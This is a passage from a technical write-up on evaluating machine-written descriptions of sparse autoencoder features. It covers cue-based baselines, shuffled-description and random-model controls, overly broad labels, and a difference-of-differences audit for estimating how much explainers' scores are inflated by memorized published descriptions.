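Chen first tried to remove the cue by joining four of these short passages into a longer one, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the four passages. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

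Cutting new passages from ordinary text worked better. Chen ran GPT-2 small and the dictionary on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and cut ten windows of 64 tokens for nearly every feature. Five contained an activation peak at a randomly chosen position, and five came from random places in the text. These are the mean simulation scores for the 49 features:

| Source of the predictions | Score |
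|---|---|
| Jev with the real description | 0.331 |
| Jev with another feature's description | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the real description | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with another feature's description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each window | 0.166 |

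The shared position cue is gone, and both scorers clearly depend on the description. Finding tokens within windows accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. Llama's result is weaker, because a rule that picks the best position separately for each feature did about as well. That rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the true activations, and with so few windows, some position will match a strong peak by chance.

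Natural windows also prevent a scorer from relying on memorized activations. Chen computed the windows' activations for the first time in this study, so no scorer could have trained on them. But Chen could not rule out that Jev had memorized some of the activations in OpenAI's release, because the developer has not disclosed Jev's training data.

New activations are easy to get wrong. GPT-2 small produces extremely large values at the first position of a text, and the dictionary had been trained on texts that begin with a special start token. When Chen left that token out, the first real word took its place and accounted for a median of 84% of the dictionary's total activation. The recomputed activations then had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the token was present. An evaluator should therefore reproduce some published activations before trusting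 new ones.

The choice of positions also needs a check. Chen discarded the first set of windows before scoring anything because the peaks clustered near the two ends. Plotting the peak positions would reveal this mistake.

### What a shuffled description can show

In the shuffled-explanation control, each feature gets another feature's description and the scorer answers the same questions again. If the score stays high, the scorer is using something other than the description, such as the marks, the text or a general idea of which words features tend to fire on. With Jev as the scorer, detection on the first 50 features fell from 0.803 to 0.504, almost exactly chance.

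The control cannot distinguish a description the explainer recalled from one it worked out from the passages. If the explainer remembers the label "tight end" and writes it for the right feature, the description predicts that feature well. Moving the description to a feature for legal citations makes the score drop sharply in either case.

Shuffling the descriptions can also fail to reveal that a scorer has memorized the data. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. A scorer that had memorized the release could produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't prove that Jev was interpreting the descriptions. Many neurons fire on the same passage, so the scorer would need the description to know which neuron's activations to recall. With the wrong description, it would recall the wrong activations or none.

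A low score with shuffled descriptions does not rule out cues either. On the joined passages, Jev's score fell from 0.476 to 0.021 when the descriptions were shuffled, although a rule that used no description scored 0.496. A scorer might use a token's position only when the description seems to fit the passage, in which case a wrong description would hide the cue's effect. The score with the real descriptions should beat both the shuffled score and the best rule that uses no description.

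Deleting the description is a poor control when the scorer is a fine-tuned model. Chen trained a small text model on Neuronpedia's centred passages for 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 others. Its score fell by 88% when the description was blank, but the same model trained from the start without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The first model failed because it had never seen a blank description in training, not because it needed the information. On natural windows its score dropped to 0.193. A better control for a fine-tuned simulator is to train a second one without descriptions and compare the two.

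### Whether the cues change conclusions

A cue does no harm if scorers ignore it and the features keep their order. Chen looked for Neuronpedia items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three language-model scorers. The scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating passages with no mark at the centre, and they rejected all five non-activating passages with a central mark. A scorer that followed the centre cue would have done the opposite. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that these scorers used the cue.

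It is less clear whether the scorers used the count cue. They did better on features where the count rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number of marks, or features that fire sharply may be easier for both the scorers and the count rule.

Chen also specified in advance a test of whether centred passages change the ranking of features. If they did, Jev's scores on those passages should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural windows. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the natural windows, so the test did not show that the cue had reordered the features.

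This is reassuring but not conclusive, since it covers only one scorer, 49 features and one dictionary. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings, it gave a positive result only once the centre cue made up about 60% of the mixture, so it could miss a smaller distortion.

Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on natural windows, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 features. The natural windows are longer and include more passages without activations, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. Whatever the cause, scores from centred passages are not comparable with scores from natural windows.

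### Subject models that have learned nothing

A description can also produce the score without saying anything about what the subject model has learned. To test for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. They used models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in four versions:

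- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input

They also ran the trained model on pure noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

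For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that scores separated trained from random single-layer models. The noise version went through the same pipeline, so it should also have scored well if cues in the marks had produced the high scores.

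The random models scored well because many of their features fire on a single word. A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, and an autoencoder can detect that. One feature of an untrained model fires on "papers", and a description that mentions the word is correct and predicts the feature's activations well.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens,

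$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $k$. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. In random models, entropy stayed low and scores fell as it rose. An evaluator who wants to support the dictionary claim should therefore compare the trained and random models on features that fire on several different tokens. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries of trained models contain nothing more, only that average scores fail to show it.

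Random models also help catch facts that the explainer adds. In one fully random model, a feature activated most strongly on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as representing nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The subject model could not have learned a concept of authority, so the idea must have come from the explainer.

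Randomised models are less useful for detecting recall. Nobody has published descriptions of a newly randomised model's features, so none can be in the explainer's training data, but these features are also simpler than a trained model's. A difference in score between the two models would combine the effects of exposure and difficulty.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained subject model and randomized part of the dictionary instead. Its autoencoders have an encoder, which determines when a feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activation. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of Gemma 2 2B, and detection accuracy was 0.88 for this version and 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary.

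This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, and the encoder could learn freely. Descriptions are about when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so this version left the most relevant part of the dictionary unconstrained. Freezing the encoder at random values is therefore a better baseline for evaluating descriptions. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

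A metric can pass this kind of test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for CLIP, a model of images and text, with an untrained dictionary and random activations. The paper's own measures, which match features to labelled concepts, dropped sharply on these controls, while another metric hardly changed.

### One description for many features

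Shuffled descriptions are an easy baseline to beat, because most of them are about an unrelated subject. A harder baseline is a description so general that it fits many features.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows how common such labels can be. Researchers had labelled 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand, using only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Some of the researchers' notes recorded differences between these features that the labels left out, such as that one fired in algebra and another in scientific writing.

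These rates probably don't apply to a random sample. Many of the Gemma features came from the same area of grammar, and the same concept can appear in several layers. Machine-written descriptions are also often longer, which makes exact matches less likely. McCann expects these descriptions to overlap at least as much in meaning, but did not test this.

Ordinary scoring cannot detect the problem. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same description, they get the same score, however little the description says about what makes each one different. McCann proposes comparing each feature $f$ with $k$ features that fire on similar text. For each similar feature $g$, a judge sees the description of $f$ and rates two passages, $t^+$, where only $f$ fires, and $t^-$, where only $g$ fires:

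$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

$J$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the described feature fires. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score much higher. McCann estimates that using eight similar features, with four pairs of passages for each, would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score. No results are available yet.

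A control that takes less work is to write roughly ten general descriptions, such as "plural nouns", "proper nouns" and "technical terms", and score all of them on every feature. For each feature, the evaluator picks the best general description using half of the passages and scores it on the other half. If the real descriptions average 0.80 on detection and the best general ones average 0.72, only 0.08 of the score depends on anything specific. This control is useful against an explainer that guesses from the subject of the passages, because such guesses tend to be broad.

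The form of the questions also affects whether a vague or partly wrong description can pass. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a random test set may contain no passage on which a rare feature fires. A scorer that always predicts that the feature does not fire then gives every description perfect accuracy.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether scoring methods can tell a correct description from one that swaps the strong and moderate activations. Yes-or-no scoring ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 of 80 artificial features, because strongly and moderately activating passages both count as a yes. Predicting activation on a fixed scale succeeded for 67, and asking the scorer to put a weak, a medium and a strong example in order succeeded for all 80. Zhang and Wang designed the test to expose this weakness, so the counts are weak evidence of how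 often real descriptions contain such errors.

Generating new text from a description is another way to detect that it is too broad. He and colleagues generated texts from a Neuronpedia description about web development instructions, and none activated the feature. Another feature was described as "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written from that description also failed to activate it.

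### What each control misses

None of these controls can show that an explainer worked out a specific, correct description from the evidence. Recall tests and descriptions written without activations are still necessary for that.

| Control | What it detects | Contamination it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Best explanation-free rule on the same items | Answers that the position or number of marks, or the order of passages, gives away | Every route that reaches the explainer, and a scorer's memory of activations |
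| Shuffled descriptions | A scorer that does well whichever description it gets | Recalled descriptions, correct guesses from shared training text, test passages the explainer has seen, and scorer memory that the right description triggers |
| Natural windows with new activations | Inflation from centred passages, and a scorer's memory of published activations | Recalled descriptions, and guesses based on the subject of the passages |
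| Random subject model | Scores that don't depend on what the subject model learned, and concepts added by the explainer | Recalled descriptions, because a new random model has none to recall |
| Dictionary with a random encoder | Scores that don't depend on what the dictionary learned | Recalled descriptions, for the same reason |
| General descriptions, or comparison with similar features | Broad labels, including guesses from the subject of the passages | Recalled descriptions that are specific and correct, and wording fitted to test passages the explainer has seen |

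## Estimating how much a score is inflated

A recall test can show that an explainer has memorized some published descriptions, but not how many points this adds to its score. To estimate that, an evaluator needs some features whose descriptions cannot be in the explainer's training data. The evaluator must also vary the passages in the prompt, because familiar passages are the most likely cue for recalling a description.

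### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator suspects that an explainer was trained on the feature descriptions of a published dictionary. For comparison, the evaluator trains a second dictionary on the same subject model, publishes nothing about it, and draws 200 features from each dictionary.

The explainer describes every feature twice. The first time, it sees the passages from a public corpus that activate the feature most strongly. For a published feature, these are probably the passages that appear beside its description online. The second time, it sees passages from text written after its training ended. The evaluator scores all 800 descriptions on other new text, in windows cut at random positions as Chen did, and uses the same windows for both descriptions of a feature. These are the mean simulation scores:

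| Features | Public passages | New passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Unexposed | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Exposed features score 0.06 higher with public passages, but recall can't explain all of that, because unexposed features also gain 0.03. A large public corpus contains clearer examples of most features than a small collection of new text, so it gives the explainer better evidence. Subtracting this ordinary advantage leaves the estimated inflation:

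$$g = (0.41 - 0.35) - (0.37 - 0.34) = 0.03$$

Statisticians call this a difference of differences. If every test feature is exposed and the claim is about undocumented features, the score of 0.41 is about 0.03 too high. If only half the test features are exposed, the average over all of them is about 0.015 too high.

### How many features the audit needs

Features vary, so the estimate has a margin of error. Suppose that the difference between a feature's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. The standard error of the estimate is then

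$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{200} + \frac{0.20^2}{200}} = 0.02$$

The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. Exposure may have had no effect, or it may have raised the score by twice the estimate, so the evaluator shouldn't report that the explainer is uncontaminated.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use the same rule to work out the smallest effect their audit of benchmark scores could detect. With 200 features per group, the smallest detectable inflation is 0.056. To detect 0.03, each group needs

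$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.20}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 700$$

features. Detecting half as much inflation takes four times as many, or about 2,800 per group. Testing each description on more windows is no substitute for more features, since 200 features remain 200 observations however many tokens the evaluator scores.

Some of the standard deviation comes from the random choice of passages. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the passages, almost none of the variance in simulation scores came from lasting differences between features, partly because whole draws scored high or low together. Averaging several draws per feature reduces this noise. If the passages contributed 0.17 to the standard deviation of 0.20 and real differences between features contributed 0.105, averaging four draws would reduce the total to about 0.135, and 320 features per group would be enough. But that requires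 1,280 pairs of descriptions per group instead of 700, so repeated draws are worthwhile only when features are scarce. Each feature also needs its own random seed, because a shared one could shift a whole group's scores.

### Matching exposed and unexposed features

A simpler method is to use only the public passages and compare 0.41 with 0.37. This gives an inflation of 0.04, but exposed features also score 0.01 higher with new passages, which suggests that they may be slightly easier to describe. In a real audit, this difference could be larger than the inflation from the leak. Researchers may publish only the descriptions that scored well, or pick features for a paper because they fire often and have an obvious meaning. Singh (2026) warns in *LeakScale* that benchmark questions a model has seen in training may likewise differ from the rest in difficulty, format and popularity.

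The best way to keep differences in difficulty from biasing the comparison is to train the second dictionary with the same code, data and settings as the published one, changing only the random seed. Which features were published is then a matter of chance, so random samples from the two dictionaries should be equally hard to explain on average. If the training code isn't available, the evaluator can pair each exposed feature with an unexposed one from the same layer that fires about as often, about as strongly, and on a similar variety of tokens. The evaluator can also match features on difficulty, using scores from an older explainer that cannot have read either set of descriptions. Scores from the explainer under test are unsuitable for this because exposure may have changed them.

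Matching can leave very few cases to compare. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, tested a model that answers questions about tissue slides. They compared patients whose slides were in its training data with patients whose slides were not, within the same cancer types or the same kinds of question. In four comparisons, accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher for patients in the training data, but each comparison had only 14 to 58 clean cases, meaning cases from patients outside the training data. The largest gap was between 71.8% accuracy on 78 training-data cases and 64.3% on 14 clean cases, and its standard error is about 14 points. The agreement in direction among the four gaps adds little evidence, because the comparisons appear to sort the same 58 clean cases in different ways.

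An unpublished dictionary is also partly exposed, because it will contain some of the published features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. They also cite earlier work that found more than 90% for GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries of a different design.

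Suppose a share $q$ of the features in the unexposed group are copies of published features, and the explainer can use its memory of a published feature equally well on the copy. The estimated inflation is then $(1-q)g$, where $g$ is the true inflation. If 30% are copies, an estimate of 0.03 would mean a true inflation of about 0.043. If 90% are copies, a true inflation of 0.03 would be measured as 0.003, which is too small for any realistic audit to detect.

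Removing the copies from only the unpublished dictionary would make its group harder, since Paulo and Belrose found that features that recur in more dictionaries have higher detection scores on average. The evaluator should therefore remove shared features from both groups, which for the Llama dictionaries would still leave about 90,000 features in each. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that don't recur across seeds mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect on the subject model's output. An estimate based on the remaining features may therefore not hold for the stable features that people care about most.

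### What the subtraction still assumes

Even with matched groups, the estimate is correct only if public passages would have raised both groups' scores equally without any exposure. Suppose many features in the exposed group fire on software licences, which are common in the public corpus but rare in the new text. The new passages would then be poor evidence for those features, and the exposed group's scores would fall more when the evaluator switched to them, even if the explainer had memorised nothing. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can match features on how often they fire in each collection and choose public and new passages with similar activation strengths.

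Xiao and Cheng measure contamination by how much better a model answers the original benchmark questions than paraphrased ones. This gap can badly overstate contamination. On HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the right ending for a passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. They therefore subtract an uncontaminated model's gap from every other model's gap.

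An evaluator can also compute the difference of differences for a second explainer that describes the same features from the same passages, but whose training ended before the descriptions were published. For descriptions published in October 2024, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 would work. If its difference of differences is also 0.03, something about the features or passages is responsible, not recall. This check also works for stable features, which have no unexposed version in any dictionary of the same subject model. The two explainers should be about equally capable, because they may otherwise differ in how much they benefit from better evidence.

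Comparing the overall scores of old and new explainers is a poor way to estimate inflation, because newer models are usually better as well as more exposed to the test material. Xiao and Cheng grouped 69 models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. For GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the estimated effect of exposure was strongly positive or strongly negative depending on how they averaged results across questions.

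Gorla and Puduppully (2026) provide a real two-by-two comparison in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*. They tested Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables, against a control built from the same base model. The control had learned the answer format but had not trained on those tables. Tabula led by 17.9 points on 12 stock and financial datasets. They had found answers for this kind of data in Tabula's training tables. On 14 other datasets, Tabula trailed by 0.1 points. The difference of differences is therefore 18 points.

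Some of those points could reflect skill. The control scored 48 points above a simple guess on the financial data and only 7 on the rest, so the financial tasks were much easier. One of the inputs was often almost identical to the answer, and a model that had become better at reading tables could have gained more from that. Similarly, if the exposed group of features is much easier than the rest, better evidence may raise its scores more.

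### Creating exposure deliberately

An evaluator who can train the explainer doesn't need to assume that exposed and unexposed features are alike. Singh used 2,048 new database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing to reveal which was right. Singh trained one copy of a language model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half. Each task could then be used to compare a copy that had seen the answer with one that hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two kinds of task.

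For features, the evaluator would write descriptions for an unpublished dictionary, split them into two halves with near-duplicates kept together, and fine-tune one copy of the explainer on each half. Both copies learn the style of the descriptions, so the difference between their scores on a given feature comes from whether each copy was trained on that feature.

The result would show the effect a particular amount of exposure can have, but not what an explainer learned from the web. Singh repeated each training example 32 times, whereas a feature description may appear online only once. The measured effect also depends on choices such as how strongly to apply the fine-tuning.

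Deliberate exposure is most useful for checking that an audit works. Xiao and Cheng tested their audit on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on known material. They measured an inflation of 18.7 points for models trained on the test-set questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the training-set questions. An evaluator can likewise run the two-by-two audit on a deliberately exposed explainer. If the audit fails to detect the known exposure, a negative result for another explainer is only weak evidence that it wasn't exposed.

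### Recall that the audit would miss

New passages may also lead an explainer to reproduce a published description. Exposed features then score higher in both columns, so the subtraction removes part of the effect. In Singh's experiment, exposure added an average of 6.3 points on the original tasks and 6.3 on reworded ones, so subtracting one from the other would have hidden almost all of the effect. Singh's reworded tasks kept the identifier the model had learned to associate with the answer, so the closest parallel is a prompt that contains the feature's number. New passages without a number should trigger less recall.

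If the two groups are well matched, they should score the same on new passages, so the 0.01 gap in the example could itself come from recall. Exposure would then have added the full 0.04 gap on public passages. An evaluator should report the 0.04 beside the 0.03 and explain that it depends much more on how well the groups are matched.

An explainer can also benefit from general knowledge of a well-studied subject model. If it was trained on many papers about GPT-2, it may guess the kinds of features researchers usually find there. This helps with both dictionaries, so it cancels out of the estimate. Gorla and Puduppully found a similar leak in a task where the model predicts the weekday of an exercise session from its date. None of the exercise records they searched for was in Tabula's training data, but they found 844 unrelated records that gave the weekday for one of the dates, so removing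 duplicate records would not have prevented the leak. For features, repeating the audit on a little-studied subject model may reveal some of the effect, although the two models' features may also differ in difficulty.

If all explainers' scores are inflated equally, their ranking doesn't change. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on original questions and again by their scores on paraphrased ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Exposure to contamination may vary more among feature explainers, because a set of descriptions can be published after one explainer's training cut-off and before another's. Ranking them therefore requires running the audit on each one.

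### Explainers with undisclosed training data

The audit also works for a closed model whose developer doesn't disclose its training data. The evaluator has to be certain only about the unexposed features, which is possible because nobody has published them. The other features are possibly exposed, so the estimate averages over those whose descriptions were in the explainer's training data and those whose descriptions weren't. If a fifth of the descriptions were, an average inflation of 0.03 means 0.15 on that fifth, but the average is still the right correction for the mean score.

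If the developer gives no training cut-off, the evaluator can collect text from after the model's release date. The model should have no web access, and its version should stay the same throughout the audit. The developer might also train later models on the audit's requests, so it is safer to assume that those models may have been exposed to the features.

Another option is to avoid material the models may have seen in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on a Middle East conflict that escalated in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 points in the conflict, the models received only information that was already public.

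This method gives a clean score without estimating the inflation, and that score is often sufficient for the explainer claim. In the worked example, the evaluator could report 0.37, the score for unexposed features with public passages. If the claim also has to hold for text the explainer has never read, the evaluator would report 0.34 instead.

### What to report

For tissue-slide benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues would require a list of the training data, its overlap with the test, and separate scores for leaked and clean cases. Besides the text collection and the number of draws, which are on van der Ben and colleagues' checklist, a report on feature descriptions should state:

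- the exact versions of the explainer and scorer, their training cut-offs, and whether they had web access
- the date on which the features and their descriptions became public, and the share of test features that are exposed
- how the evaluator divided the features and passages, and what happened to near-duplicates
- how many prompts and descriptions the evaluator tried, and which features guided the revisions
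- the scores of shuffled descriptions and of the best explanation-free rule on the same test items
- all four mean scores from the audit, with the number of features, the standard error of the estimate and the smallest inflation it could have detected
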